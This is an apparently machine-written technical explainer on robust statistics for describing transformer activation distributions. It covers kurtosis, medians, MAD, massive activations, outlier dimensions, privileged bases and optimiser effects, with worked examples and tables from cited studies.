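# Robust statistics for describing activation distributions in transformers

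## What an activation distribution is and why a few values dominate it

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Researchers who want to understand a model, or to store its numbers in fewer bits, often begin by describing how the activations are distributed, including their average, their typical size and how often extreme values occur. In a trained transformer, a handful of activations can be thousands of times larger than the rest, and the usual summaries then mostly reflect those few values. Robust statistics is the study of summaries that stay close to what they would be without the extreme values.

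### The array of activations

Most of the activations discussed here are in the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer contains attention, which lets one token position draw on others, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position alone. Both have a residual connection, which adds their output to their input instead of replacing it (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Attention Sink in Transformers*). A large number that one layer writes into the stream can therefore stay there until a later layer cancels it.

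For one text, the activations form an array whose three axes are layers, token positions and dimensions. A dimension, which many papers call a channel, neuron or feature, is one coordinate of the activation vector, and d is the number of dimensions. The LLaMA-2-7B model has 32 layers and d = 4,096, so a 1,000-token text yields about 131 million activations.

Suppose we hold the layer fixed, since the scale changes with depth. "The distribution" can still mean several different collections of numbers:

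- the d activations of one token;
- the activations of one dimension across all tokens;
- all the activations of the layer, pooled.

A kurtosis of 50 means something different in each case, and so does a median.

### Outlier dimensions, massive activations and sink tokens

An outlier dimension is a dimension whose values are extreme on a large share of tokens. A few dimensions can dominate a model's activations. In *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization*, Kaliaperumal (2026) fine-tuned BERT-base, a small language model from 2018 with 768 dimensions, on a question-answering task and recorded its activations on 64 validation samples. The top 1% of dimensions (seven or eight) held 15% of the energy, the sum of the squared activations, at the input and 55% at layer 11. Kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, rose from 9 at the input to 271 at layer 11, compared with 3 for a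 Gaussian. These results come from one small model with one training seed and few samples, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

A massive activation is a single activation hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, usually in a fixed dimension and on very few tokens. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) maps where they occur in LLaMA-2-7B. They first appear in the second layer, in dimensions 1415 and 2533, persist through the middle layers and fade in the last ones. Half are on the first token of the text, 40.5% on full stops and 9.5% on the underscore token.

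Attention also concentrates on those positions. For each token, attention assigns weights that sum to one across the positions it can draw on. A sink token is one, usually the first, that receives a very large share of these weights despite carrying little content. Su and colleagues report that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token frequently gets the largest weight in 98% of attention heads, the units that compute attention in parallel. An and colleagues found that over 95% of the activation outliers in the residual stream lie on tokens that are also outliers in attention.

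Massive activations tend to appear abruptly. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found that the first token's vector in Qwen3-4B looks much like its neighbours' until layer 7, where the feed-forward network and the normalisation step before it sharply amplify it. The vector then keeps nearly the same length and direction through the middle layers, whatever the text. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in LLaMA-3.2-1B, where the values in the three largest dimensions jump at the second block and then hardly change until the late blocks. A layer-by-layer plot of a non-robust statistic for such a model should therefore show a jump and then a plateau, and both may come from a few values that a single layer wrote.

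The kind of outlier one sees depends on which set of values one examines. Suppose an outlier dimension stays around 50 on every token while the other dimensions stay near 1. Its value is extreme among the d values of any one token, but not among the dimension's own values across tokens, which cluster around 50 and may well have a kurtosis close to 3. A massive activation on the first token is extreme in both comparisons, but it does not appear in the second token's vector. Pooling values across tokens and dimensions mixes the two cases, and a single statistic computed from the pooled values cannot distinguish them.

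Papers use these terms inconsistently. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports massive activations in the representation of every token in the Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 models. Under the definitions above, these sound more like outlier dimensions.

### How large the values get

*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) is the widest survey of activation sizes in recent models. Chen, Tian and colleagues ran the same 5,000 text samples, about 19.5 million tokens, through 27 versions of openly available models and recorded the largest absolute activation. For the 24 versions in their main analysis, they also report the median absolute activation of the token with the largest activation, at one representative location per model. The ratios below are calculated from their figures.

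| Model | Largest activation | Median size in the same token | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 696,320 | 31.2 | about 22,300 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 43,008 | 5.94 | about 7,240 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | 3.14 | about 5,630 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | 0.578 | about 2,620 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 167 | 0.225 | about 740 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.42 | about 280 |

Qwen3.5-9B has a larger peak than Qwen3.5-27B in this table but a smaller ratio, because its ordinary activations are also larger.

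These peaks are stable across samples of text. When Chen and colleagues repeated the scan on random subsets of 1,000 samples for four models, the peak kept its order of magnitude, with a coefficient of variation (standard deviation over mean) of about 10% at most. In 22 of the 24 main models, the largest activation was in the residual stream. Within a model family, the peak usually grew with the number of parameters, and *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* reports the same trend. The peak varied much more between families than within them. Qwen2.5 and GPT-OSS showed the jump and plateau, while in Qwen3.5 and Gemma the largest value built up more gradually with depth.

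The rarity of the extremes is clearest in Qwen3-8B. At the chosen layer, the hundredth-largest activation is 16,896, but the activation at the top-1% mark is only 4.05. The median within the peak token is 3.14, well above the layer's top-10% mark of 1.32, so that token seems to have large activations in most of its dimensions, in addition to its one huge value. Even the median therefore depends on whether it is taken over that token or over the whole layer.

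The higher the power to which a statistic raises activations, the more the largest value dominates it. Qwen3-8B has 4,096 dimensions. Suppose that in the peak token one activation is 17,664 and all the others have the median size of 3.14. The large activation then makes up 58% of the sum of absolute values and 99.99% of the sum of squares. In the sum of fourth powers, all the others together contribute about four parts in a trillion.

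### Ten numbers, before and after

The standard statistics are easier to compare on a list short enough to check by hand. Take these ten activations:

−6, −3, −2, −1, −1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 6

Now multiply the last one by 100, so that 6 becomes 600, and leave the other nine alone.

The **mean** is the sum of the values divided by their count, n. The **variance** is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. (Many textbooks divide by n − 1 instead of n, which doesn't affect the argument.) Averages of powers like these are called moments. **Kurtosis** combines two moments by dividing the average fourth power of the distance from the mean by the squared variance. Some software reports excess kurtosis, which subtracts 3 so that a Gaussian scores zero.

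The other family of statistics works by sorting. A **quantile** is the value below which a stated share of the data lies, and the **median** is the 50% quantile. When the number of values is even, the median is the average of the middle two. The **median absolute deviation**, or MAD, measures spread as the median of the values' distances from their median. In the original list the median is 0 and the sorted distances are 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 6, 6, so the MAD is 2.

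| Statistic | Original list | After 6 becomes 600 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mean | 0 | 59.4 |
| Variance | 10.2 | 32,478 |
| Standard deviation | 3.19 | 180.2 |
| Kurtosis | 2.68 | 8.11 |
| Median | 0 | 0 |
| 75% quantile (eighth value) | 2 | 2 |
| MAD | 2 | 2 |
| MAD × 1.4826 | 2.97 | 2.97 |

Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 puts it on the scale of a standard deviation, because half of a Gaussian's values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of its centre and 1 divided by 0.6745 is 1.4826. In the original list, the scaled MAD (2.97) and the standard deviation (3.19) nearly agree. In the altered list they differ by a factor of about 60, and a gap that large is a useful warning of extreme values. Researchers already apply the scaled MAD to quantities derived from activations. *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026), a method for detecting whether test questions leaked into a model's training, standardises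 its layer-by-layer measures with the median and 1.4826 × MAD so that a few extreme samples cannot inflate the scale.

The mean after the change, 59.4, is far from all ten values. The kurtosis, 8.11, is the highest possible for ten values. The large value enters both the numerator and the denominator, and the kurtosis of n values cannot exceed n − 2 + 1/(n − 1). Once one value dominates, the kurtosis depends mostly on the number of values, so multiplying by a million instead of a hundred would give the same figure.

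The standard deviation has a related defect, which statisticians call masking. In the altered list, the value 600 is only 3.0 standard deviations from the mean, because it pulls the mean towards it and inflates the standard deviation. It is about 202 scaled MADs from the median. Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, show the same effect with five length measurements, one with a misplaced decimal point (63.1 for 6.31). The wrong value scores 1.79 using the mean and standard deviation, which is below their outlier cutoff of 2.5, but 1,277.5 using the median and MAD.

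### Breakdown point and influence function

The breakdown point of a statistic is the smallest share of the data that must be replaced with extreme values to move the statistic arbitrarily far. One value is enough to do this to the mean, so its breakdown point is 1/n, which statisticians round to zero because it shrinks toward zero as n grows. The variance and all higher moments also have a breakdown point of zero. Kurtosis is a ratio and has an upper bound for any given n, but a single value can push it to that bound, and the bound increases without limit as n grows.

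The median and the MAD have a breakdown point of about one half. Rousseeuw and Hubert note that no higher value is possible, because the clean data must be in the majority. If we multiply the four largest of the ten numbers (6, 3, 2 and one of the 1s) by 100, the median is still 0, and the MAD rises from 2 to 4.5, which is within the range of the ordinary values. If we also multiply the other 1 by 100, half the list is extreme and the median rises to 49.5.

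Other quantiles fall in between. A 75% quantile becomes extremely large when about a quarter of the values are, and a 99% quantile when about one in a hundred are. If 1% of a token's dimensions in a transformer are outliers, the 99% quantile over that token falls at the boundary between the outliers and the other values, so a small change in the number of outliers can shift it a great deal.

The breakdown point measures how many bad values a statistic can tolerate, while the influence function describes how a single value's effect on the statistic depends on where that value lies. For the mean, the effect grows in proportion to the value's distance. Changing 6 to 600 in the list above shifts the mean by 59.4, and changing it to 6,000 shifts it by 599.4. For the variance, the effect grows with the square of the distance, and for the fourth moment, with the fourth power. The median has a bounded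 influence function, as *Detection and treatment of outliers for multivariate robust loss reserving* (2022), a paper on insurance claims, notes when contrasting it with the mean. The median depends only on which side of the middle a value lies, so changing 6 to 600 has the same effect on it as changing 6 to 6,000.

### The price on Gaussian data

Sorting statistics are much safer than moments, but people still use moments, partly for their efficiency, which is how precisely a statistic estimates a quantity from a given amount of data. On Gaussian data, the mean is the most efficient. *The Asymptotics of Wide Remedians* (2024) gives the median's efficiency in large samples as 2/π of the mean's, or about 63.7%. A median over 1,000 values is therefore about as precise as a mean over 637. The MAD loses more efficiency, and *Tests for scale changes based on pairwise differences* (2016) puts it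 at 37% of the standard deviation's. The loss is smaller in small samples. For ten Gaussian values, *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) gives 72% for the median and 47% for the MAD.

Rousseeuw and Hubert describe a compromise, M-estimators, which treat values near the centre much as the mean does but limit the influence of distant ones. A tuning constant sets where the limit begins. M-estimators recover part of the lost efficiency, but the analyst must choose and justify the constant.

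The Gaussian figures also overstate the efficiency of the mean and the standard deviation, because they assume exactly Gaussian data. *De-meaning Simulation Studies* (2026) notes that the efficiency of both can be arbitrarily low on distributions very close to a Gaussian, and the activations in the table of models above are not close to one. Most of this work also has plenty of data. With the 4,096 dimensions of one token, an efficiency of 37% is still equivalent to estimating the spread from about 1,500 Gaussian values.

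A more serious problem is that the median may not measure the quantity of interest. When that quantity is the mean, as the same paper says of some simulation studies, the median is the wrong tool. For example, the energy of a token's vector is a sum of squares, and the massive activation supplies nearly all of it, so a summary that leaves out that activation's contribution loses real information about the model.

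Researchers can respond to such data in three ways. They can use kurtosis, which is so sensitive to extreme values that it helps detect models in which individual dimensions behave unlike random directions. They can use medians, ratios and quantiles, which describe the ordinary activations and hardly change when a few values become extremely large. Or they can first separate the outlier dimensions and sink tokens from the rest, then compute statistics for each part.

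## The case for kurtosis

Researchers usually use kurtosis on transformers to find out whether a model treats some dimensions differently from the rest, not to describe a typical activation. The evidence is a small number of very large values. When such values appear during training, kurtosis can rise from 3 into the hundreds.

Kurtosis needs no cutoff, whereas counting large activations requires one, and no cutoff suits every model. For the peak tokens in Chen and colleagues' survey, a cutoff of 6 would be 27 times the median activation in Qwen3.5-27B, but more than half of the activations in Gemma-3-27B-it would exceed it. Kurtosis also does not depend on the activations' scale, because multiplying every activation by 10 multiplies both the average fourth power and the squared variance by 10,000.

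Kurtosis also has a known reference value. If no dimension is special, the kurtosis of one token's activations should be close to 3, whatever the model's width. The largest activation has no such fixed reference, since the expected maximum of a Gaussian sample grows with sample size.

### Tails, not peaks

Kurtosis measures how extreme a distribution's tails are, although people often describe it as a measure of how sharply the distribution peaks. Westfall (2014), in *Kurtosis as Peakedness, 1905-2014. R.I.P*, calls that description an error because kurtosis indicates almost nothing about the shape of the peak, and its only unambiguous meaning concerns the tails. Vidmar and Vratanar quote a 1927 definition by William Gosset, who published as "Student", in which curves with a kurtosis above 3 have longer tails than the normal curve and curves with a kurtosis below 3 have shorter ones.

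Values near the mean contribute little to kurtosis because it averages the fourth powers of distances from the mean, measured in standard deviations. A value within one standard deviation adds at most 1 to the sum of fourth powers, while a value ten standard deviations away adds 10,000. In a Gaussian, the 68% of values within one standard deviation supply less than 4% of the kurtosis. Westfall shows that values in this range usually supply a small share in other distributions too.

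A distribution with a flat top can have a very high kurtosis. Suppose 99.9% of a layer's activations are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the other 0.1% sit at −100 or 100 in equal numbers. The kurtosis is about 937. Without the extreme values it would be 1.8, as for any uniform distribution. The lowest possible kurtosis is 1, which *The Statistical Meaning of Kurtosis and Its New Application* gives (as an excess kurtosis of −2) for data split equally between two values. A high kurtosis in a transformer is therefore good evidence that a few activations lie far from the mean, but it doesn't show how the others are distributed.

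### Why an ordinary vector should score 3

The reference value of 3 comes from *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023). A privileged basis is a coordinate system whose axes behave differently from random directions. In theory, the residual stream should not have one, because every layer reads from it and writes to it through matrices that can represent any linear map. We could therefore rotate the whole stream without changing the function the model computes, by adjusting the matrices to undo the rotation wherever a layer reads and apply it wherever a layer writes.

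If training picks its coordinates arbitrarily, a large feature (some property of the text that the model represents) should be spread over all of them, with each coordinate getting roughly 1/√d of its size, or about 3% when d is 1,280. Yet other researchers had already found particular coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage and colleagues wanted to know why such large values line up with the axes, so they needed a way to measure the alignment.

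Their argument for using kurtosis has four steps:

1. Without a privileged basis, each feature lies along a direction that has nothing to do with the axes, so we can treat it as a random direction.
2. To draw a random direction in d dimensions, one can draw d independent Gaussian numbers and rescale the resulting vector to length one. This works because a cloud of such vectors looks the same after any rotation. The coordinates of a random direction therefore look like a rescaled Gaussian sample.
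3. A token's activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Scaling a Gaussian gives a Gaussian, and so does adding independent Gaussians, so the token's d activations also look like a Gaussian sample.
4. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3, so the kurtosis over the d activations of one token, averaged over many tokens, should be about 3.

The third step needs only one feature in a random direction, because the coordinates of that direction already look Gaussian. The expected ratio of their average fourth power to their squared average square is exactly 3d/(d + 2), which is 2.995 at d = 1,280. The kurtosis of 1,280 Gaussian values has a standard deviation of about √(24/1,280), or 0.14, so a single token is enough to distinguish a kurtosis of 3 from one of 5.

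Elhage and colleagues state that a kurtosis above 3 implies a privileged basis, but that a kurtosis of 3 does not rule one out. If each dimension carried a separate feature and the strengths of those features followed a Gaussian, the axes would be fully meaningful and the kurtosis would still be 3. They think this unlikely because they expect many features to be sparse, meaning absent from most tokens.

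A low kurtosis can also indicate a special basis. If every activation in a token were either 1 or −1, with equal numbers of each, the vector would be aligned with the axes in a very unusual way, and its kurtosis would be 1. The argument implies that the coordinates should look Gaussian in every respect, and kurtosis measures only one. Elhage and colleagues chose kurtosis from several possible measures of how Gaussian a sample is. It suits their problem because the departures they had seen were large values.

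### Rotating the model

Elhage and colleagues first counted outliers with a fixed threshold in a transformer with 200 million parameters and d = 1,280. Over a test batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, 20 to 60 dimensions in a typical layer had an absolute activation above 6 at least once. That count depends on the amount of text as well as the threshold, since a dimension needs to exceed the threshold only once to be counted. The mean kurtosis per token was far above 3, but fell to almost exactly 3 after a fixed random rotation of the same activations.

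The random rotation is a good check on the method, but we learn little about the model from it. It points any vector in a random direction, even one with a single non-zero coordinate, so the kurtosis has to fall to about 3. Because the rotation preserves the vectors' lengths and the angles between them, the drop confirms that the extreme kurtosis depends on how the vectors are oriented relative to the axes.

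Elhage and colleagues then looked for the part of the model, or of its training, that singles out the axes. They first tested LayerNorm, a normalisation step that rescales each token's vector. In its standard form, LayerNorm also subtracts the mean over the dimensions and multiplies each dimension by its own learned number, and both operations depend on the axes. The researchers replaced it with a version that skips the subtraction and uses a single learned number for the whole vector, so that rotating the vector does not change how it is rescaled. The model performed equally well, and the tails of its activations were, if anything, heavier.

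The second possible cause was rounding error. Computers store activations with limited precision, and adding a small number to a large one loses digits, so a model might benefit from keeping features of different sizes in separate coordinates. With the new normalisation, Elhage and colleagues could rotate all the weights of a trained model and test it again. The loss (the model's average prediction error, about 3.02 before rotation) rose on average, but by far less than it varies between random initialisations.

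This left open whether rounding matters during training, so they trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. In the shared-rotation model, every layer reads from and writes to the residual stream through the same rotation, so all the layers compute in one coordinate system while the stream uses another. In the independent-rotations model, every read and every write has its own rotation, so no two layers share a coordinate system.

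Both models had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3 in the residual stream. After the rotation, just before the feed-forward network, the shared-rotation model had tails about as heavy as the ordinary model's, while the independent-rotations model had only slightly heavy tails, mostly in early layers. The outliers therefore appear in the coordinate system in which the layers compute, and they become large only when all the layers use the same one. Both models also matched the ordinary one in loss, so a transformer doesn't need a privileged basis to work well.

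A threshold would have made these comparisons harder to read because each model has its own scale. The result depends on whether a kurtosis score is near 3 or far above it, and kurtosis is best suited to this kind of question.

### Adam against SGD

The remaining possible cause was the optimiser, which turns gradients into weight changes. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights along the gradient. If we rotate the weights, train, and rotate back, we get the same model as without the rotation. Adam, the standard choice for language models, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Each weight therefore gets its own step size, and the result depends on the coordinates the weights are stored in. This fits the shared-rotation model, in which the weights and the outliers share a coordinate system.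 Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam for this reason, but said they had not proved it was the cause, because a mechanism they hadn't thought of could also be responsible.

Two other researchers later compared the optimizers directly by training a 12-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a synthetic dataset of simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD with momentum, which is also unaffected by rotation. The excess kurtosis of the residual stream rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 (a kurtosis of 3) throughout training with SGD, even though SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

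That makes a strong case that Adam causes the privileged basis in this model. It is much weaker evidence about models a thousand times larger, where SGD would be expensive to test. Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026), in *S2D*, also blame the separate scaling of each weight in AdamW, a common variant of Adam. They found larger outliers in image encoders with more pre-training, from CLIP to SigLIP to SigLIP2. But those encoders differ in more than training length, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the optimiser.

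### Averaging over tokens first

Elhage and colleagues compute one kurtosis per token and then average. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, reverse the order. Let X be the array of activations at one layer, with n rows for the tokens and d columns for the dimensions. For each dimension j, they first compute its root-mean-square size over the tokens:

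s_j = √( (1/n) Σ_α X_αj² )

They then take the ratio of moments over those d sizes:

Kurt(X) = ( (1/d) Σ_j s_j⁴ ) / ( (1/d) Σ_j s_j² )²

This RMS kurtosis is 1 when all dimensions have the same size and approaches d when one dimension dominates. With four dimensions of sizes 10, 1, 1 and 1, it is 3.77. He and colleagues do not subtract a mean and report that subtracting one makes no qualitative difference.

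The two versions have different reference values. If every activation is an independent draw from the same Gaussian, the kurtosis per token is about 3, but the RMS kurtosis is about 1 because the sizes s_j are all nearly equal. A value of 3 is therefore unremarkable in Elhage and colleagues' version, but in He and colleagues' version it means that the dimensions differ considerably in size.

Averaging over tokens first also gives an identity that relates outlier dimensions to the similarity between tokens. Scaling X so that the average squared activation is 1 does not affect the kurtosis. The denominator becomes 1, so Kurt(X) is the average of s_j⁴.

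X has two Gram matrices, which are tables of inner products. The feature matrix F = XᵀX has one row and one column per dimension, and F_ij is the sum over all tokens of the product of dimensions i and j. Its diagonal entries are F_jj = n·s_j², so the sum of their squares is n²d·Kurt(X). The input matrix G = XXᵀ has one row and one column per token, and G_αβ is the inner product of the vectors for tokens α and β.

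The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal, and it stays the same if we move the last factor of a product to the front. Hence Tr(FF) = Tr(XᵀXXᵀX) = Tr(XXᵀXXᵀ) = Tr(GG). For a symmetric matrix, the trace of its square is the sum of all its squared entries. If we split F into its diagonal and the rest, we get

n²d·Kurt(X) + Σ_{i≠j} F_ij² = Σ_{α,β} G_αβ²

The right-hand side is large when tokens resemble one another. It equals nd² if all n token vectors are orthogonal and of equal length, and n²d² if they are all identical, a condition called rank collapse. He et al. argue that similar tokens therefore put upward pressure on the kurtosis, but they say the argument is not fully rigorous because the correlations between dimensions (the second term on the left) could grow instead.

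An example with two tokens and two dimensions shows how wide that gap is. If both tokens are (1, 1), the input matrix has four entries equal to 2, so the right-hand side is 16. The kurtosis is 1 and contributes 8, and the correlations contribute the other 8. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees, to (√2, 0), leaves the input matrix and the right-hand side unchanged, but it raises the kurtosis to 2, the maximum, which contributes all 16. Rotations never affect the similarity between tokens, so similarity alone cannot explain why outliers line up with the axes, and something else, such as Adam, has to select the coordinates.

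The identity does limit how high the RMS kurtosis can go. The correlation term cannot be negative, so if the token vectors have equal lengths, the RMS kurtosis is at most d times the average squared cosine similarity over all pairs of tokens (counting each token paired with itself). A layer with a very high RMS kurtosis must therefore have tokens that point in similar or opposite directions. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, He and colleagues found that the layer with the most extreme outliers had a kurtosis that peaked above 1,000 and an average similarity between tokens that peaked above 0.8, at about the same point in training. They add that the association depends on whether the optimiser scales each weight separately.

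### Kurtosis during training

He et al. used RMS kurtosis mainly to compare ways of training a model. Their default was a six-layer transformer with about 130 million parameters and d = 768, trained with AdamW on computer code. They tried LayerNorm, the simpler RMSNorm (which does not subtract the mean), and RMSNorm without learned parameters. Kurtosis rose sharply during training in all three cases. It reached the highest value in the version without learned parameters, so high kurtosis does not require learned scales in the normalisation layers. Outliers also appeared when they moved the normalisation from before each attention and feed-forward step to after it.

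The size of the increase is less clear than its direction. He and colleagues report a peak over four orders of magnitude above the starting value, but by their formula, kurtosis at d = 768 can only range from 1 to 768, which is less than three orders of magnitude.

Removing the normalisation layers reduced the outliers, but transformers without these layers are usually hard to train. He and colleagues therefore designed a replacement, the Outlier Protected block. It multiplies the output of each attention and feed-forward step by a small factor before adding it to the residual stream. It also normalises the queries and keys, the vectors that attention compares, so that a token's attention cannot all go to one position. It can also rescale the input to the non-linear function in the feed-forward network.

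The Outlier Protected block trained as fast as the standard block and matched its perplexity, a measure of prediction error. At 1.2 billion parameters, both models reached a perplexity of 13.9, and kurtosis in the Outlier Protected model peaked at about 20. At 7 billion parameters, kurtosis averaged over layers exceeded 600 in the standard model and stayed below 10 in the Outlier Protected model. The 7-billion-parameter models were trained on only 6 billion tokens, which is very few for their size.

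The optimiser mattered as much as the architecture. Lower learning rates reduced kurtosis, and so did a larger ε, a constant in Adam's denominator that reduces differences between the weights' step sizes. The most informative result came from SOAP, an optimiser that rotates the weights into a learned coordinate system, applies AdamW there and rotates the result back. If Adam's outliers come from its dependence on the coordinate axes, SOAP should produce fewer of them. He et al. tested this on 125-million-parameter models trained on books and Wikipedia. The table gives RMS kurtosis after training, averaged over layers. Gated attention is an earlier design for reducing outliers that keeps the normalisation layers. Each row adds a change to the one above, except that the SOAP row returns to the small ε.

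| Training setup | Standard block | Gated attention | Outlier Protected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Default settings | 25.6 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Dropout removed | 46.7 | 28.8 | 7.1 |
| Higher learning rate | 61.4 | 28.8 | 12.0 |
| Larger ε | 43.6 | 16.0 | 6.0 |
| SOAP instead of AdamW | 5.1 | 16.7 | 1.2 |

SOAP lowers the standard block's kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 without any change to the architecture. With gated attention, SOAP does no better than a larger ε. Each setting has only one value, so a gap as small as that between 16.0 and 16.7 means little. He and colleagues conclude that the extreme outliers in large language models come from an interaction between the normalisation layers and optimisers that scale each weight separately. This qualifies the TinyStories result. Adam may be necessary for outliers in an ordinary transformer, but their size also depends heavily on the architecture.

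Kurtosis may also give early warning of a failing run. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (Hernández-Cano, Schlag and colleagues, 2025) tracks an uncentred kurtosis per token, averaged over tokens, in models trained with 8-bit numbers, whose narrow range makes large outliers dangerous. In one failed run, the kurtosis of the queries, keys and values in attention had departed from its usual slow growth by about 3 billion tokens. The overall size of the gradient did not spike consistently before 12 billion, and the loss diverged at about 15 billion. The paper compares this run with a single successful one, so we don't know how often a similar rise would be a false alarm.

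The printed formula for that measure divides the average fourth power by the variance of the squared activations, a ratio that would fall as outliers grew. The surrounding description fits a denominator of the squared second moment instead, so the formula is worth checking before reuse.

### Finding neurons with a single concept

So far, high kurtosis has been a sign of a problem with the coordinates, or at least of something unplanned. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) treats it as a sign of interpretable structure. A neuron here is one unit inside the feed-forward network (MLP), not a dimension of the residual stream. When it is active, it adds a multiple of its output weights to the stream. Multiplying those weights by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into predictions gives each token in the vocabulary a score, which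 indicates how strongly the neuron promotes or suppresses that token.

Avrahamy and colleagues compute the kurtosis of these scores. A neuron that strongly promotes a few related words and hardly affects the rest should have high kurtosis. They describe such a distribution as having a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, but their method relies only on the tails.

They tested the idea on neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that earlier work had identified as promoting a single concept. The median such neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and than 95% in OLMo-7B. Training appears to create this high kurtosis. In OLMo-2-7B, the median excess kurtosis started near zero, rose sharply early in training and became highest in the middle and final layers.

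Given those percentiles, kurtosis is useful for shortlisting concept neurons but can't identify them by itself. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, a 90th-percentile cutoff selects 1,000 and still misses half of the known concept neurons. Some of the other selected neurons may represent single concepts that nobody has identified yet.

Most neurons mix several concepts, so Avrahamy and colleagues built a method, ROTATE, to separate them. It searches for a direction close to the neuron's weights whose vocabulary scores have high kurtosis. The objective rewards log(1 + excess kurtosis) and penalises the angle between the new direction and the original weights. After finding a direction, ROTATE masks the tokens with the most extreme scores so that the next search finds a different direction. It repeats this 50 times. The method uses only the model's weights and needs no input text.

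The test used a language model to describe each direction and then write sentences that did or did not match the description. A direction passed if the matching sentences activated the neuron significantly more strongly than the others. Across four layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, 46% to 71% of the directions passed, compared with 33% to 49% of directions from sparse autoencoders (networks trained to rebuild activations from a few learned directions) and 17% to 25% for a random baseline. Removing a direction from a neuron's output weights reduced the related tokens in text decoded from those weights by 87% to 90%. Removing a different direction from the same neuron increased those tokens by 14% to 24% on average, with a very wide spread.

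High kurtosis alone was not enough to produce these results. Avrahamy and colleagues tried FastICA, an established algorithm that also maximises kurtosis, on the token embeddings most similar to each neuron's weights, and it performed at about chance level. Their method's success seems to depend largely on the penalty that keeps each direction close to the neuron. The method can find only concepts that correspond to words in the vocabulary, so it misses neurons that, for example, track a token's position or regulate the model's confidence.

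Glitch tokens also caused problems for the search. The model hardly encountered these tokens in training, and their vectors can have extreme lengths. One such token can produce a huge score, and therefore a high kurtosis that doesn't reflect any concept. ROTATE often converged on these tokens until Avrahamy and colleagues excluded a list of known ones in advance.

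## The case for medians, ratios and quantiles

The glitch tokens that distorted ROTATE's results show that one extreme value can easily determine the kurtosis. The alternative is to describe the ordinary activations with medians and quantiles, and then state how far the largest activation lies from them.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) summarise three models this way in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. The table gives the absolute values of the activations at one layer of each model, pooled over all the tokens of a text.

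| Model | Largest | Second | Tenth | Top-1% mark | Top-10% mark | Median |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 2,622 | 1,547 | 45.7 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 1,264 | 781 | 43.5 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 5,296 | 182.8 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The LLaMA-2-7B row covers about 40,000 activations. All but 1% of them are smaller than 1.1, yet the largest is about 13,000 times the median. The row shows how small the ordinary activations are, how large the extremes are and how quickly the sizes drop between them. Their kurtosis is roughly 20,000, and it would hardly change if the median were 0.02 instead of 0.2.

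### A threshold for massive activations

Sun and colleagues call an activation massive if its size is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median size at that layer. They describe this definition as loose. In LLaMA-2-7B, four activations meet it. The fifth-largest, at 156.9, does not qualify because it is only about 800 times the median.

Sun and colleagues' definition fails on small models. In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) studied Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. In the smallest model, a few activations at layer 3 are much larger than the rest and stay in the same dimensions across tokens and texts, just as in larger models. But they are well below 100, and the largest is only 83 times the median, so the model has no massive activations under the definition.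 The same ratio is 2,350 in the model with 1.4 billion parameters and 3,200 in the largest model.

The limit of 100 is fixed, so it is stricter for some models than others because their activations differ in scale. The limit of 1,000 times the median avoids that problem, but the ratio rises gradually past 1,000 as models grow, with no clear point at which to divide them. In Chen and colleagues' survey, the largest activation in Qwen3.5-9B was 956, far above the first limit, but only about 280 times the median for its token, which is below the second.

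Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues dropped both limits and tracked the largest activation relative to the median. Every layer has a largest activation, even in an untrained model, so without a threshold this measure shows how far a layer's largest activation stands above the rest, but not whether the layer has massive activations.

### The max-to-median ratio

For a set of activations x, the max-to-median ratio is

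r = max |x| / median |x|

The ratio is 1 when all the activations have the same size, and it has no upper limit. Multiplying every activation by the same number leaves it unchanged. For Gaussian activations, it is about 5.0 with 768 dimensions and 5.6 with 4,096. This reference value rises slowly with width, and the increase hardly matters when trained models have ratios in the thousands.

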